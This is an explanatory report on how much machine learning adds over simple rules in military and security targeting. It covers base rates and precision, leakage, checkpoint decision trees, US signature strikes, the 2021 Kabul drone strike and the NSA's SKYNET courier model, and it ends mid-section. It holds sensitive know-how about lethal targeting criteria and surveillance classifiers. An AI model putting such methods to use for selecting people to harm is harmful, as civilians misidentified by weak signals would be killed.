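# How much machine learning adds over simple rules in military and security targeting

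## Base rates, simple rules and how to measure what a model adds

Armies, intelligence agencies and police forces decide which people, vehicles and buildings to watch, stop or strike. They have long relied on informants, observation, rules of thumb and analysts' judgement. In recent years they have added machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from statistical patterns in past examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. A machine-learning model can sort more records than any staff of analysts could read, but that does not mean it sorts them better than a short checklist would. A few simple measures are enough to frame that comparison.

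### From records to a target list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American military doctrine on the subject, defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. A target is any entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that commanders consider acting against. The doctrine sets out a cycle of six phases:

1. the commander's objectives;
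2. the development and prioritisation of targets;
3. an analysis of the available capabilities;
4. the decision and the assignment of forces;
5. the mission itself;
6. an assessment of the results.

Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners already know and can schedule. Dynamic targeting covers those that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour window. The question of what a model adds arises mostly in the second phase of targeting, when staff decide whether a person or building belongs on the target list. Police forces use different terms, but they do the same kind of sorting to produce a list of people to stop or visit.

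Much of the raw material comes from pattern-of-life analysis, which means inferring who someone is or what they are doing from records of their movements, contacts and habits. If a phone spends every night in one house and every Thursday at the same garage, an analyst can guess where its owner lives and works. Doing this by hand for one person takes some weeks, whereas a classifier, a program that assigns each case to a category, does it for a whole population at once.

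Engineers turn the records into a table with one row per person and one column per feature, such as calls made at night, towns visited in a week, or the share of contacts already under suspicion. They label the rows of people whose category they believe they know. A training procedure then adjusts the model's weights until the labelled members of the category score high and everyone else scores low. Finally, the engineers run the model on the full table to score every person. The steps are the same for images, except that the inputs are pixels and the model scores patches of the picture for categories such as "truck" or "launcher".

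To turn a model's scores into a target list, someone has to choose a threshold, and everyone above it goes on the list. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, points out that raising the standard to protect civilians means missing more real targets. Wolf also separates classification from two other steps at which a civilian can be targeted by mistake: the earlier legal decision about which class of people may be attacked, and the later search for the individual. A model can correctly classify a man as a member of an armed group, and the strike can still kill the cousin who now carries his phone. People in conflict zones may change numbers and devices at short notice, and Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) on Israeli digital tools in Gaza concludes that phone location data alone cannot establish that a specific person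 is in a specific place.

### The basic measures

Five quantities describe how well any such method works, whether it is a neural network or a soldier with a checklist.

- Base rate = people in the category ÷ whole population. This is the share who really belong, before any evidence about an individual.
- False alarm rate = people wrongly flagged ÷ all people outside the category.
- Miss rate = people in the category whom the method fails to flag ÷ all people in the category.
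- Precision = people correctly flagged ÷ all people flagged.
- Lift = precision ÷ base rate. This gives how many times better the method does than picking at random.

The first three determine the other two. With base rate b, miss rate m and false alarm rate f:

precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

When b is very small, the term (1 − b)f dominates the denominator, because almost everyone is outside the category and even a small fraction of them is a large number of people.

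In an invented example, an agency holds records on 1,000,000 adults, of whom 5,000 belong to an armed group, a base rate of 0.5%. A simple rule, a few stated conditions that a person could apply without a computer, finds 60% of the members and wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. A machine-learning model finds 80% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The table also includes a random draw of as many people as the model flags.

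| | Random draw | Simple rule | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 13,950 | 32,850 | 13,950 |
| Correctly flagged | about 70 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 13,880 | 29,850 | 9,950 |
| Members missed | about 4,930 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 9% | 29% |
| Lift | 1 | 18 | 57 |

The model is clearly better than the rule. It misses half as many members, raises a third as many false alarms and has three times the precision. Yet seven in ten of the people on its list, nearly 10,000, are not members. That may be a good result if analysts use the list to decide whom to look at more closely, but using it as a list of people to kill would mean targeting all of those non-members.

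A stricter threshold would raise precision but miss more members. Suppose the agency raises the threshold until the model wrongly flags only 0.1% of outsiders and finds only 40% of members. The list shrinks to 2,995 names and precision rises to 67%, but the model now misses 3,000 members instead of 1,000.

Overall accuracy, the figure officials and vendors find easiest to quote, is nearly useless here. The model in the table classifies 98.9% of the population correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would score 99.5%. When one category is rare, always predicting the common one earns a high accuracy score. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists this problem among the recurring faults of published machine-learning research.

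### What a fair test would compare

Lift compares a model with random choice, but no security service chooses at random. A fair test would also compare the model, on the same data, with the best simple rule that experienced staff can write down, a short statistical formula with a handful of inputs, and a human analyst working from the same records. An agency needs the model only for the gain over a simple rule. In the invented example, the rule alone has a lift of 18, and the model multiplies that by a little over 3 to reach 57. An agency that announced "57 times better than chance" would be accurate, but it would credit the model with the improvement that the rule achieves alone.

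Even the factor of three may overstate the model's advantage, because the two lists differ in length. If staff tighten the rule with one more condition so that it flags 13,950 people, as the model does, and 2,500 of them are members, the rule's precision is 18% and the model's advantage falls to a factor of 1.6. A fair comparison therefore fixes the number of people flagged, or at least shows how each method performs across a range of list lengths.

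Lift also depends on where the search takes place. If informants first narrow the population to 20,000 people in one district, of whom 2,000 are members, the same model with the same miss and false alarm rates flags 1,780 people and is right about 90% of them, for a lift of 9. Precision has tripled and lift has fallen by a factor of six because the informants raised the base rate to 10%. (Error rates may also differ between populations, so a test should check them.) A lift figure means little without its base rate, and even the two together don't show whether the checklist would have done as well.

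### Short formulas against expert judgement

Human analysts, who did the job before, may be a weak baseline for judging a model, since experts in other fields have often predicted less accurately than statistical formulas. The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed studies in which trained people and formulas predicted the same outcomes, and found that the formulas generally did better. Decades of further studies mostly agreed. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the research on human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly level. The experts' experience made no difference to the pattern, and they did relatively worse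 when they had information from interviews.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared human judges with two kinds of formula. One used the weights that best predicted the outcome in past cases. The other put the inputs on a common scale and added them up with equal weights. The table gives four of the comparisons as correlations with the real outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

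| Outcome predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and the fitted weights in three cases out of four. The exception was the psychiatric data, which covered 861 patients and 11 test scores, or nearly 80 patients per input, while the grades came from 90 students and ten inputs. Dawes estimated that fitted weights begin to outperform equal weights at about 15 to 20 cases per input. With fewer cases, the fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the sample. The admissions committee's score of 0.19 is less reliable because it rests on only 23 students.

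Dawes explained that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival. In another study, 43 bank loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better.

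So a model that outperforms analysts may do so only because it adds up the evidence consistently, which a points scale on paper also does. To find out what machine learning adds, a targeting office should also test a checklist written by its own analysts. These results may not carry over to targeting, because none of the studies involved it and they gave the formula and the expert the same codable facts. An analyst watching live video may see a child walk into a building, which the formula's data would not include.

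### When simple rules keep up with complex models

The contest between a simple rule and a complex model is closer than intuition suggests, and its outcome depends on the conditions. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain why with a standard decomposition of prediction error:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is error from a method too rigid to represent the true pattern. Variance is error from a method so flexible that a different sample would have produced a different model. Noise is what nobody can predict. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off between bias and variance with daily temperatures in London. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 days. More complex curves followed the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple one best predicted the other days. The complex curves had fitted the random variation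 in the sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

A simple rule has some bias but low variance. This trade-off improves predictions when there are few cases per input, when the outcome is hard to predict from any input, and when the inputs overlap so much that weighting them carefully changes little. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that equal weights do well when there are ten or fewer cases per input and the inputs explain at most half the variation in the outcome. Variance shrinks as the number of cases grows, so a simple rule that beats a more complex model on a hundred examples may lose to it on a hundred thousand.

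How much a complex model adds also depends on how stable the world is. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) calls this the "stable-world principle": complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. His main example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu-related visits to doctors from search queries. Its engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search terms. The system had learned the winter pattern of ordinary flu, and it underestimated the swine flu that arrived in the spring of 2009. The engineers then expanded it to about 160 variables, after which it overestimated visits in 100 of 108 weeks. From 2007 to 2015 its average error was 20%, compared with 9% for a rule that used only last week's figure. In a later forecasting contest, no model beat this rule one to two weeks ahead, but a neural network did best at three to four weeks.

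Complex models do better under the opposite conditions, when there are many reliably labelled examples, the pattern is stable, and the inputs are informative only in combination. Image recognition is the clearest example. No single pixel shows whether a photograph contains an aircraft, nobody can write a short rule for combining the pixels, and an aircraft of a given type looks much the same next month. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise contrast machine learning's success in perception tasks with its poor record in predicting what will happen to people.

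Targeting includes some problems that favour machine learning and others that favour simple rules. Spotting vehicles in satellite pictures tends to favour machine learning, at least until the other side starts to use decoys. Picking out members of a clandestine group from phone records tends to favour simple rules, because confirmed members are few and have good reason to change their habits. Even fifty million phone histories are a small data set for learning what a member looks like if only a few dozen belong to confirmed members. Most of Gigerenzer and Brighton's tests compared simple rules with older and smaller models than those now in use, so they are a reason to run the comparison with current models but do not guarantee the same result.

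### Leakage and the civil war forecasts

Leakage can make a comparison between a model and a simple rule misleading. It is a testing error in which the model has access to information it would not have in real use, which inflates its score. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a medical study that tried to predict high blood pressure and included the use of blood-pressure drugs as an input. A targeting equivalent would be a column recording whether an analyst had ever requested a person's file. The column would predict the label very well in testing, but it would be blank for any suspect analysts had not yet considered. Leakage also occurs when the same people appear in both the training data and the test data, or when a model meant to forecast the future trains on records from after the test period.

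Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models, such as random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees), forecast civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan searched the literature, found 124 papers, and kept the 12 that forecast civil war, tested their models on separate data, and had published their full code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and those four were the only ones that reported complex models did better. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so information passed from one to the other. In another, some inputs were stand-ins for the outcome.

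When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the analyses, the complex models in three of the four papers no longer did any better than logistic regression. In the fourth, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01, measured by the probability of ranking a random war case above a random peaceful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The logistic regression models did about as well even though researchers had built them to explain past wars and had never tuned them for prediction. Leakage had affected both kinds of model, but the complex ones were more flexible and so fit the spurious patterns more readily.

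Even without leakage, models are hard to compare when the test data contain few real events. One of the other papers tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The model scored 0.85, with an uncertainty range of 0.66 to 0.95, and its lead over the rival models could have been due to chance. Nine of the 12 papers reported no uncertainty range when they compared models.

Machine learning can still be useful for forecasting violence. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, a study of two decades of detailed local data from Colombia and Indonesia, found that models reliably identified places with persistent high violence. Detailed histories of different kinds of violence also predicted better than simply assuming the past would continue. But the models were poor at predicting new outbreaks and escalations, the events an early-warning system is meant to predict.

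The civil war papers had public data, an outcome that historians can largely agree on, and expert reviewers. The reviewers still missed the errors, and outsiders found them only because the code was open. Leakage is also common in other fields. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, now includes a review of legal research that found problems in 156 of 171 papers. A performance figure for a classified targeting system, released without code or data, deserves less trust than the civil war papers did before anyone checked them.

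### Why ground truth is scarce in targeting

Every measure above requires that someone eventually learn who really belonged to the category. These independent facts, called the ground truth, are often missing or disputed in targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which people or sensors can perceive, from its functional ones, which describe what it does for the enemy. It states that functional characteristics usually cannot be observed directly, and that reaching a plausible conclusion about them can involve "speculation". An observer can recognize a tank on sight, but has to infer that a house is a command post or that a man who drives between two towns is a courier. An error rate calculated against such inferences measures agreement with the people who made them.

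The first problem is that the labels may be wrong. Human Rights Watch describes positive-unlabelled learning, a technique for finding suspected militants that starts with people the military already suspects and searches the rest of the population for others who resemble them. Nobody has confirmed the status of most people in the second group, and even those in the first are only suspects. If some of the original suspicions were wrong, the model will reproduce those mistakes and still score well against the same labels. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft argues that a model trained on records of past campaigns, including American "signature strikes" on people whose identity was unknown, would likewise treat old mistakes as correct answers.

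Later outcomes do not correct errors in the labels, because a dead man cannot explain why he was driving between the two towns, and those who killed him may not want to reopen the question. People the model did not flag seldom receive any scrutiny, so the miss rate stays unknown. Dawes described the same problem in milder settings, such as a waiter who expects a poor tip, gives poor service, receives a poor tip, and becomes more confident in his own judgement.

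In the invented example, an agency could estimate the precision of the model's list to within about five percentage points by thoroughly investigating 300 names drawn from it at random, before anyone acted on them. Misses are harder to estimate. Only one in a thousand of the people left off the list is a member, so investigators would have to examine 10,000 of them to find about ten members. Where there is no outcome data, an agency can still build an equal-weights checklist, but it cannot tell how well the checklist works.

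An easier substitute for such an audit is to have an analyst review each name that the model proposes. This review is useful only to the extent that the analyst judges independently of the model, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without weighing contrary evidence, can undermine that independence. An analyst who sees the score first and has a minute to decide may approve the name without adding any information.

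## Rules of thumb without machine learning, from checkpoints to drone strikes

Soldiers and analysts used rules of thumb to tell attackers from civilians long before they had machine learning. In a few cases, they left records detailed enough to judge the results.

### Vehicles approaching checkpoints in Afghanistan

A soldier at a checkpoint has a few seconds to a minute to decide whether an approaching car carries a family or a bomb. NATO gave its troops in Afghanistan a sequence of steps: shout, show the weapon, fire a warning shot, fire at the grille or tyres, and shoot to destroy the vehicle. The steps set out what soldiers may do next, but not how to tell whether the car is a threat.

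Keller and Katsikopoulos (2016), in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, examined how soldiers at checkpoints judged whether a vehicle was a threat. They coded 1,060 incident reports from 2004 to 2009 that WikiLeaks had published. In 1,053 incidents the people in the vehicle were harmless, and the other seven were successful suicide attacks. Soldiers killed or injured 204 civilians in these incidents. The reports cannot show how many other attackers the checkpoints deterred. The soldiers relied on a single cue, whether the driver slowed down, stopped or moved aside when they signalled. They nearly always escalated if he did not, and stopped escalating as soon as he did. General orders to take more care did not help. After commanders issued new directives in 2009, civilian deaths in such encounters ran at 36, 45 and 38 a year.

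Keller and Katsikopoulos proposed replacing the soldiers' rule with a fast-and-frugal tree. This is a short series of yes-or-no questions in which at least one answer to each question ends the process with a decision. Doctors at a Michigan hospital had adopted one for patients with chest pain and did better with it than without. The checkpoint tree has three questions:

1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If so, treat it as civilian.
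2. If there is only one, does the driver ignore the signal to slow down or stop? If so, treat the vehicle as hostile.
3. If the driver complies, is there any other sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report? If so, treat the vehicle as hostile, and otherwise as civilian.

The first question comes from military instructors and other experienced personnel, who reasoned that insurgents would not waste two suicide attackers on one car. This question alone settled 84% of the incidents. The table shows what the tree would have done with the 1,053 harmless vehicles.

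| Type of vehicle | Vehicles | Wrongly flagged by the tree | Civilians the soldiers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several occupants | 890 | 0 | 183 |
| One occupant, not complying | 74 | 74 | 10 |
| One occupant, complying, no other sign | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| One occupant, complying, other sign | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 1,053 | 78 | 204 |

On this count the tree would have cut civilian casualties from 204 to 78, or by more than 60%. Nearly all the reduction comes from vehicles with several people in them. In one report, soldiers fired on a white Toyota Corolla approaching too fast, after intelligence warned of a possible Corolla car bomb. They wounded one of the two people in the car and a child. The tree would have cleared the car at the first question.

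The figure of 78, however, is a count of misclassified drivers. As a casualty estimate, it assumes that soldiers would have hit every driver the tree flags and harmed nobody else. In a companion study, *Tying up loose ends*, Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel (2014) calculated from the same reports that shots aimed to kill hit someone 72% of the time, which would reduce the 78 to about 56. But 35 of the 204 casualties came in the 857 incidents that went no further than a warning shot. If soldiers had gone that far with the 975 vehicles the tree clears, the same rate of harm would add about 40 casualties. These two rough corrections give a total of about 96, so the tree would have cut casualties by about half.

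The test was also retrospective. Keller and Katsikopoulos designed the tree from interviews before they obtained the reports, which makes leakage unlikely, although the companion study did use the reports to help order the questions in a close variant of the tree. The calculation also assumes that a soldier can count heads in a moving car in time, which they acknowledge may require telescopic sights or infrared equipment.

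Nobody can calculate the tree's miss rate, because there were only seven suicide attacks and the reports on them don't say how the vehicle behaved. They describe the damage, and each mentions a single dead attacker. Even the pattern of lone attackers is uncertain, since with only seven cases, up to a third of such attacks could still involve two or more people. If the tree had caught all seven, it would have flagged 85 vehicles, and about 8% of them would have been attackers, roughly 12 times the base rate of 0.7%. The other 78 would have been harmless even in this best case.

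The companion study simulated 200,000 approaching vehicles to make up for the missing data. With its best decision trees, about 80% of the simulated attackers and 2% of the civilians were killed or injured. But the threat estimates came from German instructors who had served only in Kosovo. Those estimates imply that about 2% of all approaching vehicles carry an attacker, three times the share in the Afghan reports, even though the reports leave out every car that soldiers immediately judged harmless.

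The same scarcity ruled out a comparison with a statistical model. A model trained on the 1,053 harmless vehicles would learn never to flag anyone. The number of occupants is the only feature available for the seven attacks, so a model trained on those as well would flag every lone driver, including 163 harmless ones. Where researchers have had enough data to compare the two methods, simple trees have performed nearly as well as statistical models. Keller and Katsikopoulos cite a test on 30 data sets in which the best statistical model classified 82% of cases correctly and the best simple tree 78% when most of the data was used for training. When only 15% was used, the scores were 76% and 75%. In another test, on 216 buried objects at a site in Alabama, a simple tree found all the unexploded munitions with a false alarm rate of 3%, and a support vector machine, a more complex machine-learning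 method, did no better.

Attackers can also learn the rule and put a second person in the car. Keller and Katsikopoulos reply that the army can then change the tree. It could probably do so faster than it could retrain a model that needs many new examples, but it would first learn of the attackers' new tactic from a successful bombing.

### Signature strikes

While the checkpoint tree works mainly by clearing people, the United States used lists of signs to choose people to kill in its drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen. A signature strike targets people whose names the attacker does not know but whose behaviour or characteristics match signs of militancy. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in an abstract published in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), wrote that signature strikes made up the vast majority of American drone attacks. He cited a Reuters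 count that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed from 2008 to 2010 were top- or mid-level figures.

The Obama administration never published its criteria. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected the signs that officials, mostly anonymous, had described to reporters. For Pakistan they included:

- training camps and gatherings of militant groups;
- convoys resembling those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run;
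- travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound;
- possession of explosives, or work on a car bomb;
- contact with known militants;
- armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border.

Cameron Munter, a former American ambassador to Pakistan, gave a blunter definition: "a male between the ages of 20 and 40." The criteria for Yemen were reportedly stricter and usually required evidence of a plot against Americans.

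These signs vary widely in how strongly they indicate that someone is a militant. Few civilians build car bombs, so seeing someone do it is strong evidence. Carrying a gun is weak evidence in Yemen, where nearly all men are armed, as Heller pointed out in a lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013). Munter's definition is weaker still. If men of that age make up 15% of a population and every militant is one of them, the sign has a lift of about 7. At a base rate of 0.5%, 97 of every 100 men who fit the definition are not militants. Heller judged strikes on people transporting weapons or on known al-Qaeda compounds lawful in principle. He found three other signs never sufficient: being a military-aged man in an area of known terrorist activity, consorting with militants, and travelling with armed men by truck in al-Qaeda territory.

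Nobody can work out the precision of signature strikes from official figures without knowing how officials classified the dead. Becker and Shane (2012) report in *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* that the government in effect counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later proved him innocent. Under this rule, a strike that kills five unknown military-age men counts as five correct identifications unless later intelligence clears them. Officials defended the rule as "simple logic", since people found near a senior al-Qaeda operative were probably up to no good. Others inside the government objected, and one told the reporters, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are." The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* also notes that military doctrine does not define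 the term "signature strike".

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later denied that the government counted this way. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) reported that 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015 killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants, which would make non-combatants 2% to 5% of the dead. Outside organisations estimated between 200 and 900 non-combatant deaths, or roughly 8% to 35% of a similar total. The figures cover every kind of strike, so they give no separate error rate for signature strikes. The office argued that it had intelligence unavailable to outsiders and that militants spread false reports, but it released no case-by-case evidence that would settle the difference.

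Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA when it expanded signature strikes in 2008, gave the fullest public defence of them in *To keep America safe, embrace drone warfare* (2016). He called the data behind them "near encyclopedic" and said the strikes drew on several kinds of intelligence with a long history. He quoted letters captured from Osama bin Laden's house, including one in which a lieutenant complained of losing 20 fighters who had gathered for a holiday. The strikes could also kill leaders by chance. In June 2015 one killed the head of al-Qaeda in Yemen without the CIA knowing he was there, according to a Washington Post account quoted in Roll Call's *Al-Qaeda Leader Killed in Signature-Based Drone Strike* (2015).

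The letters are good evidence that the strikes killed real fighters and frightened others, but they do not help to count the mistakes. Zenko, in *Evaluating Michael Hayden’s Defense of CIA Drone Strikes*, averaged the counts of three monitoring groups and estimated that 144 of the 532 people killed in strikes Hayden authorised, or 27%, were civilians. But that estimate combines signature strikes with strikes on named people. By 2023 the United States had largely phased out signature strikes, according to *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (2023).

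### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Analysts with a list of suspicious signs can also go wrong when they have hours to watch one man. In August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and scores of Afghans at Kabul airport, officials had intelligence that another attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Khan (2023) reported in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* that analysts then saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound.

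The driver was Zamarai Ahmadi, a 43-year-old employee of an American aid organisation. A strike cell in Qatar followed him around the city for eight hours. Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed* describes military documents showing that analysts wrongly concluded a package loaded into the car held explosives. Ahmadi was carrying containers of water. The crew then fired a Hellfire missile that killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

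At a briefing the next day, General Hank Taylor called the car an "imminent ISIS-K threat" and pointed to large secondary explosions (Rev, *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30*, 2021). But military analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, and within three hours had assessed that at least three children were dead. On 17 September the Department of Defense called the strike a "tragic mistake".

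The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people and attributed the strike to "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns", The Intercept (2021) reported. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. He found no violation of the laws of war, but listed errors that included failing to notice a child just before the strike, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

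White Corollas are very common in Afghanistan, and ordinary drivers also stop at houses and load containers, so each cue was weak. Together they seemed strong only because the analysts had started from the tip and interpreted everything afterwards in light of it. Eight hours of watching gave them more observations but no independent check on the first one. Said warned against generalising from a "very unique" strike carried out under great time pressure. *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, a commentary in Just Security, disputed this, arguing that the case raised questions about the whole drone programme's methods.

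### Error rates in the Pentagon's casualty files

Military records from the air war against the Islamic State support the commentary. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) drew on 1,311 confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. In 35 of the 60, they found the exact place and surviving witnesses.

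| Cause of civilian harm | Share of cases in Pentagon records | Share of incidents at visited sites | Share of deaths and injuries at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaking civilians for fighters | 4% | 17% | nearly a third |
| Failing to detect civilians | about 20% | 37% | nearly three-quarters |

Some incidents had more than one cause, so the rows overlap. The visited sites were not a random sample, and 17% of so few incidents is only a handful of strikes. Still, the military was likely to undercount misidentification, because its investigators interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases, and the command that had approved a strike often reviewed it too. Two researchers on a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff had predicted such an undercount, because few troops were on the ground to see who had died.

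In the individual cases, analysts made the same kind of mistake as in Kabul. In November 2016, a task force looking for an explosives factory in Syria assumed that white bags in a compound held ammonium nitrate. It hit a truck, interpreted the flashes that followed as secondary explosions, and used them to justify bombing three buildings. Reviewers later found that the flashes were reflections and the compound was probably a cotton gin. According to online reports, nine civilians died; the military acknowledged two deaths. In Mosul, a coordinator searching for a dark, heavily armoured car bomb chose a family's station wagon with no visible armour, and the strike killed seven people. At the visited sites, misidentification was as common in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones.

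These percentages are shares of the cases in which civilians were harmed, not of all strikes. American forces carried out more than 50,000 airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years, and nobody checked a random sample of them on the ground. The files therefore show that human analysts repeatedly misidentified people and that their own records understated this, but they do not provide a false alarm rate or precision to compare with a model's.

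A model's apparent value therefore depends heavily on which human method it replaces. Almost any system that uses more evidence would improve on "a male between the ages of 20 and 40" or a tip about a white Corolla, but so would a better checklist. A better checklist already exists for the Afghan checkpoints, and a model there would have only seven attacks to learn from.

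## The NSA's search for couriers in Pakistani phone records

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, also had only seven examples when it trained a model to find al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan. Couriers could lead to the men they served. The CIA, for example, found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one through phone calling patterns. *SKYNET* (2012), a set of 20 top-secret slides subtitled "Courier Detection via Machine Learning", describes the NSA's attempt. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides, and The Intercept (2015) published them. Internal documents about targeting models rarely become public, and this one gives error rates for both the model and a simpler method on the same data.

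### The data and the test

The analysts used bulk call records from Pakistan's major phone companies. These metadata show when a call took place, which numbers it connected and which antenna carried it, but not what anyone said. The analysts scanned about 55 million "selectors", the NSA's term for identifiers such as phone numbers and SIM cards. These were all the selectors that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For each one they calculated 80 features of its daily routine, contacts and travel, such as the number of different mobile cells it had appeared in and its average number of incoming calls a day. They deliberately left out call chaining (following the contacts of known suspects), so a phone could score highly only if its use resembled a courier's.

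The NSA's ground truth was seven pairs of phone number and SIM card that it attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It did not report how the attributions were made, or whether the seven pairs belonged to seven different people. If one person used two of the pairs, a model trained on one would find the other more easily than it would find a different courier's.

Because they had only seven known couriers, the analysts used hold-one-out testing. They set aside each courier in turn, trained the model on the other six, and checked how highly it scored that courier compared with 100,000 phones drawn at random. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier, which causes little error when couriers are rare. Even if the full pool had contained 1,000 couriers, a random sample of 100,000 phones would include only about two.

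The results give the false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate, meaning the share of ordinary phones the agency would have to flag to catch half the couriers.

### What the random forest added

In the simpler method, the analysts averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every phone by how close it came to that average, called a centroid. The more complex method was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a phone, such as whether it appeared in more than 50 cells in a month or made fewer than two calls a day. The training program chooses the questions that best separate the couriers' phones from ordinary ones, using a different random sample of phones and features for each tree. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

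The table gives the analysts' results, with the false alarm rates converted into phones out of 55 million.

| Method | Features | False alarm rate at 50% miss rate | Phones wrongly flagged | Mean reciprocal rank of couriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 50% | 27.5 million | 1/23,000 |
| Centroid | all | 20% | 11 million | 1/18,000 |
| Centroid | outgoing calls | 43% | about 24 million | 1/27,000 |
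| Random forest | outgoing calls | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1/9.9 |
| Random forest with extra training data | outgoing calls | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1/14 |

The forest's false alarm rate was about 240 times lower than the centroid's on the same outgoing-call features, and about 110 times lower than that of the better centroid, which used all the features. This is a large gain, but the centroid was a weak baseline that ranked the couriers about as poorly as random choice (last column). A centroid counts every feature, including those unrelated to being a courier, and it lowers a phone's score for travelling more than the average courier as well as for travelling less. An equal-weights checklist of the kind Dawes tested would have used only the few signs that experienced analysts thought important.

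The centroid's results also depended on which phones the analysts compared with the couriers'. In their first experiments, its equal error rate, where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate, was 10% to 20%. It did much worse when they limited the comparison to phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence allies, presumably because the excluded phones had been easy to tell from a courier's.

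To get more training examples, the analysts searched Anchory, an NSA database of intelligence reports, for reports from one office that contained the word "courier". From the phone numbers in those reports, they dropped the landlines and kept the phones whose travel looked "interesting" in a tracking tool. Adding these phones to the training data cut the forest's false alarm rate from 0.18% to 0.008%, or from about 180 phones in 100,000 to eight.

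Yet the mean reciprocal rank got slightly worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. The analysts calculated it by dividing one by each held-out courier's place in the ranking and averaging the seven results, so it depends heavily on the few couriers nearest the top. The false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate depends on the courier in the middle. If the original forest put one courier second, another fifth and the rest far down, its mean reciprocal rank would be about 1/10. If the forest with extra data put four couriers eighth and the other three far down, the result would be 1/14. The slides don't give the individual places, but both measures would fit this pattern, in which the extra data raised the middling couriers and lowered the one or two that the forest already found easily.

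### How many people the error rates imply

The forests' 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms are phones, which would belong to somewhat fewer people because some carry more than one SIM card. The 4,400 is a rough extrapolation from about eight phones in a sample of 100,000. Chance variation in that count alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

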